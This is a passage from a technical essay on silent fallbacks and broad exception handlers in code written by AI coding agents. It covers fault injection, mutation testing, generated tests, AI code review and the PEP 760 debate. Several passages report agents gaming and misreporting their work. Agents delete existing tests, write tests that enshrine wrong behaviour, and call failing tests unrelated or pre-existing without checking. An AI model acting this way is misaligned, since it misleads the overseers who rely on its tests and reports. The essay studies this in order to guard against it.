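The Java figure for try-catch lines is based on only 43 lines (37 of 43), so one or two pull requests could change it a lot. The Python figure is based on far more lines, but the tests also missed 63.1% of ordinary assignments. Much of the Python gap therefore comes from a general lack of testing, although error handling was tested somewhat less than the rest of the code.

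The researchers also labelled each line by its innermost piece of syntax, so `return 1.0` inside a handler counts as a return statement, and the 81.0% is not a count of untested handlers. Tests missed 71.4% of the return lines that agents added in Python. The study has no human comparison group, and an older study of Java libraries, described below, found that people neglect error-handling paths too.

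Agents' own tests often didn't run the code they were supposed to check. Among the Python pull requests whose test changes added no coverage, 74.8% contained new tests that ran none of the additional changed lines. A reviewer who sees new tests pass can't assume that any of them ran the new error handlers.

### Making a dependency fail

Some failures, such as a missing file, are easy to create, but a failing disk or a bank that stops responding is hard to arrange with real equipment. Fault injection causes such failures deliberately. According to *TripleAgent* (2018), developers can use it in unit tests, during system integration, and in live systems, where it is called "chaos engineering".

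Unit tests usually make errors happen with a mock, a stand-in for the real dependency. The test specifies what the mock returns or which exception it raises. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gives the example of a payment service that should attempt a charge up to three times, but retry only after a timeout. A mock bank can time out twice and then accept the charge.

The same technique can simulate a disk error in the exchange-rate function. This test replaces `open` within the `rates` module with a function that always fails:

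```python
import rates

def test_disk_error(monkeypatch):
    def broken_open(*args, **kwargs):
        raise OSError("disk read error")

    monkeypatch.setattr(rates, "open", broken_open, raising=False)
    with pytest.raises((OSError, RuntimeError), match="disk|JPY"):
        rates.get_rate("JPY")
```

Versions 1, 2 and 3 return 1.0 and fail the test. Versions 5 and 6 raise an error and pass. Version 4 also passes, because its handler doesn't cover disk errors.

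The injected exception has to match what the real dependency raises. Suppose a database library raises its own `OperationalError` when a connection drops, and an agent writes a function that catches that type and returns 0. If the mock raises Python's built-in `ConnectionError` instead, the function doesn't catch it, and a test that expects an exception passes. In production, the function would still return 0 when a connection drops.

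Few projects have tests that deliberately cause errors. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* examined code that retries an operation after a temporary failure. Close to 10% of the unit tests in the applications it covered ran code that could retry, but the temporary failure almost never occurred during testing. Only about 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests could inject such a failure, and most of those checked little more than whether the program could catch the exception.

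The same researchers built Wasabi, a tool that injects faults into a project's existing tests. Chameleon's *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, a blog post about the tool, explains that an ordinary pass or fail isn't enough to identify a retry bug. Wasabi therefore looks for specific symptoms, such as retries that never stop or have no delay between them.

Fault injection can find bugs that extensive testing has missed. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024) describes Legolas, a tool that injects faults into systems running across many computers. It found 20 new bugs in the latest releases of six well-tested systems. Those bugs made part of a service fail, so the figure doesn't show how many silent fallbacks the method would find.

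A project could adapt Wasabi's approach to look for fallbacks. Suppose an existing test checks that the euro's rate is 1.08. The tool would run it again with the disk error injected and compare the results:

- If the function raises an error, the failure has surfaced.
- If it still returns 1.08, it may have a valid second source, such as a saved copy of the rates.
- If it returns a different number without an error, somebody should look at it.

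Version 2 would return 1.0 and fall into the third group, and nobody would have to write a new test for it. If the test used the dollar, the method would miss the fault, because the dollar's correct rate is also 1.0. The method would also flag a default that the user had asked for.

### Changing a handler to see whether a test notices

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite can catch bugs. A tool makes a small change to the program, producing a "mutant", and runs the suite on it. If at least one test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the suite would probably miss a real bug of the same kind.

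Suppose the batch loop in version 7 is in a function called `book_all`, which returns the list of failed invoices. The tool replaces the handler's only line:

```python
    # original
    except Exception as err:
        failed.append((invoice.number, err))

    # mutant
    except Exception as err:
        pass
```

If the project's only test books three euro invoices, no exception occurs and the mutant survives. The developer now knows that nothing checks the list of failures, and can add a test with a rates file that has no entry for the yen:

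```python
def test_batch_reports_the_yen_invoice(rates_without_yen):
    failed = book_all([first_euro, yen, second_euro])
    assert [number for number, err in failed] == [yen.number]
```

This test kills the mutant. It also protects the requested handler, since it would fail if somebody removed the handler and the exception ended the job. It detects unrequested handlers too, since it would fail if the loop called version 2 of `get_rate` and the list stayed empty.

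A suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it. If the tool deletes a handler and no test fails, either a test is missing or the code inside the `try` block can't fail. In the second case, the mutant is equivalent and the developer can delete the handler. Anthropic's sample instruction is meant to prevent this kind of over-engineering.

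Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, applied this method to 27 long-lived Java libraries. Their tool created 12,331 mutants by changing exception-related code in seven ways, such as deleting a handler, deleting a `throw` statement or adding a handler that catches everything. The libraries' tests killed 68% of the mutants. Adding a catch-everything handler is the change closest to what agents do. It produced 98 mutants, and the tests killed 78 of them, or 80%.

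The coverage figures from the same study don't fit these results well. In the median library, the tests ran 82% of all instructions but only 45% of those inside `catch` blocks. A test can't notice a missing handler unless the exception occurs. In BCEL, a library for working with compiled Java code, the tests entered only 2% of the `catch` blocks, yet the study counts 113 of the 136 mutants with a deleted handler as killed. Many of these mutants probably failed before any test ran, because Java's compiler rejects code that neither catches nor declares certain exceptions. If so, the 68% overstates how well the tests check error handling.

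Mutation testing also takes a lot of computer time. If a test suite takes two minutes, running it against each of 500 mutants takes almost 17 hours on one machine. A team could reduce this by creating mutants only from the handlers in a new commit.

Newer tools use language models to choose the changes. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) tested a language model against fixed rules for adding faults to OpenStack, a cloud computing system. It concludes that a model can add faults suited to the surrounding code without a separate rule for each kind of fault. The tester still has to limit what the model changes and confirm that the fault occurs during the test.

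### Generating the tests

The tests for `get_rate` are short, but a large project would need a great many of them. Zhong, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models*, describe exLong, which writes such tests for Java. The developer chooses a `throw` statement, and exLong works as follows:

1. It runs the project's existing tests and records which chains of function calls lead to the method containing that statement.
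2. It collects the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the statement. In a job scheduler, for example, a job with the same name must already exist and still be unfinished.
3. It finds an ordinary test of the same method, which shows how to set up the necessary objects.
4. It gives all of this to a language model, which writes the test.

On 434 examples, 59.45% of exLong's tests were valid and reached the chosen statement, compared with 48.39% for GPT-3.5 and 30.03% for CAT-LM, a model trained to write tests. GPT-3.5 and CAT-LM are far older than the models in current coding agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well an agent would do today.

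For silent fallbacks, exLong's need for a `throw` statement to target is a bigger problem than its success rate. A function that swallows its exceptions may not have one, and versions 1 to 5 contain no `raise`, the Python equivalent. exLong can test errors that a programmer decided to report, but it has no target where the code returns 1.0 when it should have reported an error.

*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) describes Meta's system for generating tests. An engineer describes a type of bug, a language model produces mutants (versions of the code that contain the bug), and the system writes tests that catch them. Engineers working on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests. For the accounts project, the description could be "returns a default rate when the lookup fails".

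### Who decides what the test should expect

Generating a test doesn't determine the correct result. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, treats reaching an exception separately from deciding whether the test should expect it. A tool can create a rates file without the yen, but somebody who knows the accounts has to decide whether the function should then raise an error or return 1.0.

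If the agent makes that decision, it may write this test to go with version 2:

```python
def test_missing_currency_uses_default(rates_without_yen):
    assert get_rate("JPY") == 1.0
```

The test runs the handler, so coverage rises, and it would also kill a mutant that deletes the handler. None of the three Ruff rules applies, because the test doesn't use `pytest.raises`. But it makes the fault expected behaviour. A developer who later replaces version 2 with the plain function will see this test fail, and an agent asked to make the tests pass might restore the fallback.

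Agents' tests do contain wrong expectations. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 features to build in successive stages. Hidden tests checked each stage, and the agents did not see the results. The agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own last test passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour. When the agent's last test had failed, 45.2% of stages still passed those hidden tests, so the agents' own tests were a weak guide to whether the code was right.

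In 239 stages, the hidden tests found a fault even though the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed, and the preceding stage had not failed. The most common causes were faulty logic and misread specifications. Wang and colleagues examined 60 such cases and found that in 34, a specification the agent had received explicitly stated the correct result. The stages covered general features, and the study doesn't report on error handling separately. An agent could still misread a missing-rate rule in AGENTS.md in the same way, then write both the code and the test to match its misreading.

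It is safer for a person to decide the expected test results before the agent starts. For the accounts project, four lines would be enough: a missing file, a missing currency and a damaged file must each raise an error, and the batch job must continue and list the failed invoices. The agent can then write the test code.

This takes time, because each kind of failure needs its own decision and usually its own test. The analysis of version 2 found at least five exceptions that could occur in `get_rate`, so a project with 200 similar functions could need 1,000 tests. Few teams would write them all. A team could start with functions that supply amounts, permissions or other values where a plausible wrong answer does the most harm. For the rest, a linter still has the advantage of checking every file, including those whose failures nobody thought to test.

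A project also has to protect its error tests. Dipongkor and colleagues looked at Java pull requests in which the agent's test changes could have improved coverage but didn't. The agents had deleted 82 tests in these pull requests and added 31. A project can require a person's approval for any change to the files that hold its error tests.

Agents may also dismiss a test that fails. In the FeatureArc study, 367 stages ended with the agent's last test failing. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Before saying this, it had run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%). These figures don't measure how often agents write a failing test before writing the code.

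Some of the explanations may have been correct. The agent's software could check them by automatically running the failing test on the starting code. If `test_missing_currency` passed there and fails after the agent's edit, the edit caused the failure, and the gate can block the commit regardless of the agent's explanation.

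## The case for review by people and by models

The error tests for the accounts project work only because somebody decided that a missing rate must raise an error. A reviewer makes the same kind of decision about finished code. Supporters of review see its main advantage as the reviewer's ability, whether a person or a model, to read a change next to the request that led to it. A reviewer who has the request can tell whether somebody asked for the default in version 5, which a linter can't do.

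Review does sometimes catch code that hides failures, as it did with the bare handler in ArchiveBox.

### Five questions about a handler

A reviewer who looks for "bad error handling" has the same problem as an agent told to "handle errors properly". Five narrower questions give the reviewer something to check:

1. Who asked for this handler or default? The answer should be a line in the request, the specification or the project's conventions. Without this question, the reviewer can judge only what a linter judges.
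2. Which exception does it expect, and from which call? An author who can't name one was probably guessing. The call matters because the same exception can be minor from one call and critical from another.
3. What does the caller see after a failure? If the caller receives an ordinary-looking value, no later code can respond to the failure.
4. Is the fallback visible to the user? Some fallbacks are acceptable when the user knows about them, such as yesterday's exchange rates shown with yesterday's date.
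5. What happens if somebody deletes the handler? If nothing inside the `try` block can fail, the handler is clutter. If a requested job would stop halfway, the program needs it.

For versions 3, 4, 5 and 7, under their original requests, the answers are:

| Question | 3. Broad handler with log | 4. Narrow handler | 5. Default in the lookup | 7. Batch loop (correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
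| Who asked? | nobody | nobody | nobody | the specification |
| Which exception, from where? | anything, from any call | missing file from `open`, missing entry from the lookup | missing entry from the lookup | anything, from `get_rate` or `book` |
| What does the caller see? | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | a list of failed invoices |
| Visible to the user? | only in the log | no | no | yes, in the report |
| If deleted? | the error reaches the caller | the error reaches the caller | the error reaches the caller | the first bad invoice stops the job |

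Version 4 does best on the second question because it names two exceptions and each comes from an obvious call. The linter rules accept it for the same reason, but the third question reveals its fault. Version 7 does poorly on the second question, but the specification requires the loop and every failure reaches the report.

The reviewer should therefore block any handler or default that nobody asked for and that gives the caller a normal-looking result, rather than adding the answers up into a score. The reviewer can approve version 6 because its caller still gets an error.

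It would take an experiment to find out whether the list helps reviewers find more faults. The recent studies described below observed ordinary projects or tested models, and none tested a checklist like this one. Two groups could review the same pull requests, some containing version 3, 4 or 5 and others version 7, with only one group using the list. The researchers would need to count both the faults each group found and the correct handlers it rejected.

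### Setting up an automated reviewer

AI reviewers usually run when somebody opens a pull request. In the simplest design, the software sends the changed lines to a model in a single call and posts the reply as comments. Other designs have the model criticise and revise its own review, or divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product that sends a team of agents to every pull request.

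The reviewer's advantage over a linter depends on the software sending it the original request. The pull request's title and description aren't enough, because the agent that wrote the code may have written those too. If the agent describes version 2 as "adds a safe default for missing rates", a reviewer that compares the code with the description will find that they agree.

An AI reviewer needs the project's rules and the code that calls the function under review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers attributed incorrect AI comments to missing project knowledge, and 28% to code or documentation outside the pull request. To improve precision, 55% used instructions specific to their repository or team, and 46% gave the reviewer access to more code or documentation.

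For the accounts project, the instructions could turn the checklist into a task:

```
Compare the diff with the original request below, not with the pull
request's description. For each new handler, default or fallback:
- Quote the words that ask for it, or write "not requested".
- Name the exception it expects and the call that raises it.
- State what the caller and the user receive after that failure.
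- State what would change if it were deleted.
Report it only if it is not requested and it hides a failure.
```

The quotation lets a person check the model's answer in a few seconds. If the model approves version 5 but can't quote a request for a default, its approval is worth little.

Anthropic's *PR Review Toolkit*, a plugin for Claude Code, includes six agents. One of them, Silent Failure Hunter, looks for hidden error-handling problems and inadequate logging. A user can start it by asking Claude to review the error handling in a module.

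Several other sites carry copies of the agent's instructions, which may differ from Anthropic's current file. SkillsCat's *claude-agent-pr-review-toolkit-silent-failure-hunter* describes itself as a conversion of the plugin's agent. It says to use the agent on pull requests to find silent failures, inadequate error handling and inappropriate fallbacks. The copy in skills.sh's *silent-failure-hunter* lists these core rules:

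- An error without proper logging and feedback to the user is a critical defect.
- Error messages must tell users what went wrong and what they can do.
- Fallbacks must be "explicit and justified".
- Handlers must be specific, because broad ones hide unrelated errors.

These rules cover more than the linters do. Version 3 breaks the first rule despite its log entry, because the user gets no feedback. Version 5 breaks the third rule even though it has no handler. But read literally, the fourth rule also forbids the requested batch loop in version 7, so the agent needs the specification as much as any other reviewer does.

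Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the agent's accuracy. Anthropic's page lists 114,856 installs, which shows that many developers want such a tool but not how many of its reports are right. A team could test it in a few minutes by giving it the seven versions and their requests.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report the most useful test of AI reviewers in general. They started with 500 known bugs in Python projects and looked for the pull request that introduced each one. They removed bugs that they could not trace to a single pull request or that a model judged impossible to detect from the code change, which left 174. Each reviewer received the original pull request, and three language models judged whether any of the reviewer's comments identified the bug.

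The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own reviews, found about a third of the bugs. They found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the bugs, although the judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful.

Those last two figures are compatible because a comment could count as useful without concerning the known bug. For example, a reviewer could usefully suggest a clearer log message for version 3 and still leave the 1.0 in the accounts. The 78.0% therefore does not measure precision. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide whether a change can merge.

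Newer models may do better. The bugs include all kinds of faults, with no separate figure for error handling. The judges are also imperfect. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority of three experts on 71.7% of a sample of 60 reviews.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) took problems that human reviewers had raised and used tests to check whether an AI review led to the right improvement. The tools, which included Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review, identified about 40% of the problems.

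The two results favour using both people and models as reviewers, since each catches faults that the other misses. The bugs in CR-Bench-v2 had already got past whatever human review the projects did, so finding a third of them adds to what that review caught. The other benchmark includes only problems that people found, so people would score 100% by definition. Neither result shows whether models review better than people.

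To raise the model's recall, a team could ask it to report everything suspicious, but precision may suffer. The first version of *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) found that agents designed to find every hidden issue can bury the real ones among spurious findings.

AI reviewers also differ in what they look for. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that correctness and reliability accounted for 44.4% of human reviewers' concerns but only 25.5% of AI reviewers'. Specialised tools can differ greatly from that average. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of Cursor's comments concerned defects, compared with 20% of Claude Code's.

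### What a resolved comment shows

Another way to judge reviewers is to count how often developers act on their comments. The rates in the two largest studies are very different. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python repositories. Developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Zhong and colleagues looked at code suggestions in 300 projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of those from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people.

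Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Cynthia and colleagues treated a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion resolved on GitHub, which a developer can do without changing any code. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if the committed code moved closer to the suggested code and the change was still there when the pull request merged.

Both measures can mislead. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that developers had left unresolved and found that in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment. Zhong and colleagues read the replies to 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted:

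| Reason | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The suggested code was wrong | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| The developer claimed a fix, but no commit contained one | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another implementation or style | 10.2% |

The second row shows that adoption understates how often a comment helped. The fourth shows why a reply of "fixed" doesn't prove that the code was fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes the same point about a company that reported resolving 73.8% of its automated comments. That figure describes what happened in the workflow, and it would take further checks to show that developers repaired the code.

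Neither study reports separately on comments about error handling. Cynthia and colleagues sorted comments into 15 types, and a complaint about version 2 could fall under functional defects, validation or return values. We therefore don't know what share of comments about silent fallbacks lead to a repair.

### What people ask about agents' code

Human reviewers seem to ask the first question on the checklist, who asked for this, less often when an agent wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues classified the opening comment of each review discussion. Reviewers were trying to understand the change or the reason for it in 31% of these comments when people reviewed other people's code, but in only 17% when they reviewed agents' code. AI reviewers rarely ask such questions, since over 95% of their comments propose improvements or report defects.

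The study doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps reviewers don't expect a useful answer from an agent. For an unrequested handler, though, the person to ask is whoever wrote the request, who can usually say whether it included a default of 1.0.

Many agent changes receive no written comments. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents, or 22%. In a study cited by *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones, but the median pull request in both groups had no inline comments. But a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, as *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) acknowledges.

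When people do comment, they mostly discuss what the code does. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), functional correctness, logic and new features made up 38.5% of about 19,000 comments. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports that projects rejected 46.41% of the bug fixes by four agents. The researchers read 306 of the rejected fixes. About half had no clear reason for rejection, and error handling was not among the reasons identified for the others. The study would also have missed any cases where a reviewer noticed a silent fallback, asked for a correction and then accepted the change.

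All of this evidence comes from reviewers' comments, so it leaves out the faults that nobody mentioned. Researchers could use the method of CR-Bench-v2 to count those faults. They could collect pull requests that later turned out to contain a swallowed exception, mix them with examples of requested handlers like version 7, and have people and models review the same set.

### When the reviewer shares the author's habits

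A model reviewer may approve a needless fallback for the same reason that a model wrote it. Zhong and colleagues found 928 discussions in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

AI reviewers sometimes suggest adding defensive code. In one discussion that Cynthia and colleagues quote, a developer rejected an AI comment about handling an empty value, writing that "we'd like the runtime error instead". If the developer had accepted the comment, they might have added an unrequested fallback during review.

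Adopted suggestions from AI reviewers also added more code than those from human reviewers, averaging 0.24 lines compared with 0.09. The AI suggestions slightly increased the number of paths through the code, while the human ones slightly reduced it. Extra checks and handlers would have these effects, but so would many other edits.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems on 150 security tasks, including systems in which several agents share a task and one acts as the reviewer. The researchers confirmed 170 "silent failures", meaning code that passed the functional checks but still had a security weakness. Systems with several agents produced 115 of these. In 87 of the 115, the weakness began in the planning or design and the reviewing agent did not stop it.

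In one task, the planning agent left out the requirement that users must not be able to read files outside a certain folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the program after checking that it did everything in the plan. The same could happen with exchange rates. If the plan says "return the rate" and leaves out the rule about missing currencies, a reviewer that sees only the plan has no reason to reject code that returns 1.0 for a missing currency.

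That mechanism probably applies to error handling too, but the study's numbers don't. They cover security weaknesses, not swallowed exceptions. Every system used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and none had human reviewers. Most importantly, the study included only failures that remained at the end. Weaknesses that were fixed after the reviewing agent caught them would not be among the 170, so the study can't show what share of faults reviewers catch.

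Bai and colleagues also found that on 26 tasks, three or more of the systems left the same type of weakness. They caution that the shared model, the prompts or the tasks could each explain this. Parris's comparison of a language model with his scanner is similarly inconclusive.

If models do share habits, adding reviewers helps less than it appears to. Two reviewers that each find a third of the faults would together find 1 − (2/3)² = 56% if their findings are independent, but only a third if they always find the same faults. Some developers interviewed for *Level Up!* had noticed that several agents or passes sometimes caught the same problems. A team could use a different model for the review. Either way, it should give the reviewer the original request, so that the reviewer doesn't depend on the author's account of it.

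### The cost of reading everything

Agents produce code faster than people can read it. Anthropic says that code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year, that review became a bottleneck, and that its customers only skim many pull requests. If code output triples and reviewers' hours stay the same, each line gets a third as much review time.

Anthropic uses its own AI reviewer and reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. However, Anthropic sells the reviewer, and the figure counts comments rather than faults found. Somebody also has to read the additional comments and decide which are right.

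Discussions of agents' code are also slightly longer, with 11.8% more comments on average than discussions of human code, according to Zhong and colleagues. In one 16-turn discussion, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it couldn't. Some of the effort goes into fixes that are rejected, which drew about as many comments as accepted ones in a study by Abujadallah and colleagues.

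Comments on harmless handlers use up the same limited time. Of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, 112 were about code the developers had written that way on purpose, and 67 were about AI comments that were wrong. An AI reviewer that objects to every broad handler would add a discussion of version 7 to the first group.

The checklist need not take long if a tool finds the handlers first. Liu and colleagues counted about 14 broad handlers per hundred AI-written commits, which would take a reviewer about half an hour at two minutes each. Narrow handlers and defaults like those in versions 4 and 5 would add to that time. The linters don't report them, so the reviewer would have to read the code or ask a model to list them.

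A reviewer who approves a handler can save the next reviewer some work by recording the reason beside the code. In version 7, a comment such as "the specification says to continue after a failed invoice" answers the first question for anyone who reads the loop later, including an agent that might otherwise remove the handler.

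## The case for leaving broad handlers alone, and what false alarms cost

The batch loop in version 7 violates several of the rules and instructions described so far, although its specification requires it. Opponents of a ban on broad handlers argue that many of them are correct, and that developers soon ignore a tool that keeps flagging correct code.

### Where a broad handler is right

A handler has to be broad when it surrounds code whose failures the author can't list in advance. Suppose the accounts program lets customers install export plugins written by other companies:

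```python
for plugin in plugins:
    try:
        plugin.export(accounts)
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("plugin %s failed", plugin.name)
        failed_plugins.append(plugin.name)
```

A plugin can raise any type of exception, including one its author defined. If the handler named three likely types, a fourth would stop the exports from all the remaining plugins. The Python documentation accepts a broad handler in such cases. A passage quoted in Columbia CTL's *A Reminder Not to Use Bare except Statements in Python* suggests `except Exception` for a framework that runs callbacks (functions supplied by other code). In *Proposal*, a message to a Python mailing list, Simpson describes similar "boundary code" that must keep running when a function it was given fails. Simpson had used bare handlers there but came to prefer `except Exception` most of the time.

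Clean-up code often has to catch everything too. If an error occurs when a program has written half of an invoice to the database, the program should undo that half, whatever the error was, and then re-raise the exception.

Sometimes it is right to swallow an exception. Many programs send telemetry (usage statistics) to their makers. If an invoicing program can't reach the statistics server, the customer still wants the invoice booked, and no later code depends on whether the statistics arrived. A developer of SymPy, a mathematics library, described a similar case in a forum discussion of *PEP 760*. The project had three bare handlers, two of which let a build continue when it could not record the version of the code being built.

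In each of these cases, the program records the failure, passes it on, or loses nothing that anyone relies on. Version 2 is different because the caller puts its 1.0 into the accounts. W0718 reports both version 2 and the plugin loop.

### The proposal to forbid bare handlers in Python

In October 2024, Python developers Galindo Salgado and Cannon proposed removing bare `except:` handlers from the language (*PEP 760*). They argued that `except:` is ambiguous. It is a bug if the programmer meant to catch only ordinary errors, because it also catches Ctrl-C, and `except BaseException` is clearer if the programmer meant to catch everything. They planned a warning in Python 3.14, a ban in 3.17 and a tool to update old code.

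The tool would have replaced each bare handler with `except BaseException`, which behaves the same. Version 1 would still have returned 1.0 for the yen. The ban might have made programmers think about which exceptions to catch when they wrote new handlers, but version 2 would still have been legal.

People in the discussion soon counted the code that the ban would break. One search of the top 8,000 projects on PyPI, Python's public package index, found 24,633 lines with a bare handler in 1,664 projects, about one in five. *PEP 760*, another part of the discussion, includes a count of 1,429 in one research lab's main codebase. A search of GitHub returned 4.3 million results, but a similar search for an old form of `print` that current Python rejects returned 2.4 million, so much of the code on GitHub is already out of date.

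The main objection to *PEP 760*'s proposed ban on bare `except:` was that a company couldn't upgrade Python until the maintainers of every package it uses had fixed their code. Others wanted to leave the matter to linters. In the opening posts of the discussion, several people defended bare handlers that clean up and re-raise the exception. Galindo Salgado and Cannon accepted that such handlers can be correct, and gave an example from the mailing-list program Mailman, but still preferred `except BaseException`. A supporter of the ban estimated that over 90% of the bare handlers they had seen did not re-raise and should have caught `Exception`.

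The two developers then withdrew the proposal because, as they wrote in *PEP 760*, "the breakage doesn't justify the benefits here". They were judging a change to the language for everybody, including people who run old programs. That decision is weak evidence against a linter rule, which a project can apply to new code and switch off for a single line.

The counts also don't show how many of the 24,633 handlers were faults. One participant mentioned that Python's standard library contained more than 150 bare handlers. According to *PEP 760*, another participant looked at a few of them and found a bug.

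### A similar proposal that succeeded

A month later, Irit Katriel did measure how often a related construction was wrong. Python runs a `finally` block whether or not an exception has occurred, and a `return` inside the block discards any exception in progress:

```python
def get_rate(currency):
    rate = 1.0
    try:
        with open("rates.json") as f:
            rate = json.load(f)[currency]
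    finally:
        return rate
```

This function returns 1.0 for the yen just as version 1 does, although it has no `except` clause. *PEP 765* (Katriel and Coghlan, 2024) reports on a search of the 8,000 most popular PyPI packages for `return`, `break` and `continue` statements that have this effect. The search found 203, of which Katriel judged 149 (73%) clearly wrong. Another 46 were correct but were in tests for tools that detect the pattern, and the remaining eight might have been correct.

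Python 3.14 warns about these statements. The warning affected far less code than PEP 760 would have, since bare handlers were about 120 times as common (24,633 against 203). The ratio is approximate because one count came from a text search and the other from parsing syntax trees.

Alden (2024), in *Finally continuing the discussion over continue in finally*, reports that the Python developer Steve Dower objected that even this warning would disturb users over a problem that might never occur in their programs. The forum discussion of *PEP 765* later included a case where the warning made somebody's automated checks fail on code that worked as intended.

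### Broad handlers in code written by people

People wrote plenty of broad handlers before coding agents existed. de Pádua and Shang (2017), in *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, analysed 11,797 `catch` blocks in 16 open-source Java and C# projects. They calculated the share of each project's `catch` blocks that matched each pattern. The table gives the median project and the range:

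| Pattern | Median project | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses an exception that the `try` block could raise | 40.8% | 8.5–69.8% |
| Catches a generic type, such as `Exception` | 31.9% | 2.2–90.6% |
| Only logs or displays something | 9.9% | 5.1–30.8% |
| Is empty | 9.0% | 2.6–31.2% |
| Returns `null` | 6.7% | 0–19.6% |

Empty handlers were rare in most of the projects, but they made up almost a third of the handlers in the Eclipse compiler. Generic handlers were common even in well-known software such as the Spring framework, where they were 30% of 2,301 `catch` blocks.

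In the median Java project, 17.6% of handlers were generic, compared with about 75% in C#. Java's compiler requires programmers to handle or declare many exceptions, and their editors suggest the specific type. C# and Python have no such requirement, so Python may be closer to the C# figure, but the study didn't include any Python code.

These shares can't be compared directly with Liu and colleagues' figures for agents' code, which count broad handlers per commit, not as a share of all handlers. They do show that a project shouldn't treat a broad handler as a sign that an agent wrote the code. Experienced programmers can also repeat a bad habit, so the shares aren't evidence that the handlers were right. De Pádua and Shang regard a generic handler as a sign that the developer didn't know which exceptions to expect. That may be true of version 2, but in the plugin loop nobody could know which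 exceptions to expect.

### When the fault is a missing handler

The most common pattern in the table is a handler that misses a possible exception. This isn't always a fault, since the exception may reach a caller that can deal with it. But sometimes the missing handler is needed, and discouraging broad handlers could make that omission more common.

The best available count for agents comes from the build scripts in *AI builds, We Analyze*. Lack of error handling was the second most common new problem, with 63 cases, after imprecise version numbers for outside libraries. All the new problems came from 66 of the 945 files. The researchers relied on earlier tests of their detector, Sniffer, and did not check how many of the 63 cases needed a handler. Some may not have needed one, because a build should often stop when a step fails.

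Some lint rules require handlers instead of forbidding them. The ESLint rule *require-error-handling* reports calls to a language model outside a `try` block. This is reasonable, because these calls can fail from network trouble or usage limits. But one of the two examples of correct code in the rule's documentation catches every error and returns a fallback response. If that response looks like an ordinary answer, the code has the same fault as version 2.

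The rule also can't detect error handling in the calling function or in a web framework's central error handler. An agent that follows the documentation's advice to add a handler at the call anyway would write one that the project doesn't need. The rule is off in its package's recommended settings and set to "error" in the strict ones. A project that combines the strict settings with a ban on fallbacks should accept only the documentation's other example, which logs the failure and throws a new error.

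### What counts as a real fault

Supporters and opponents of these rules disagree about how many flagged handlers are real faults, but they often mean different things by "real". There are at least three possible standards. Here they are applied to W0718, which reports versions 2, 3 and 7:

| Standard | Question | Reports that meet it | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct match | Does the code contain what the rule describes? | 2, 3, 7 | 100% |
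| Worth changing | Would a developer who knows the request change it? | 2, 3 | 67% |
| Hid a failure | Has the handler concealed an error in actual use? | none, if no currency has been missing so far | 0% |

The precision falls from 100% to 0% even though the code and the rule stay the same. Liu and colleagues judged 85.9% of a sample of reports to be real, but they were checking whether the reports were correct matches, so the figure is weak evidence of how many handlers a developer would want to change.

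Precision fell in the same way in a small real example. In *Pylint false positives*, a developer ran Pylint on about 11,000 lines of their own web application and sorted the 1,650 complaints by hand. Three concerned broad handlers, and all three were correct matches. One was a bug, the only one among the 1,650 complaints, and the developer judged the other two handlers better left alone. Precision was therefore 3 out of 3 for correct matches, 1 out of 3 for bugs, and 0 out of 3 for bugs known to have caused trouble. Three reports are far too few to estimate precision, but the developer named the rule as one of a handful worth using.

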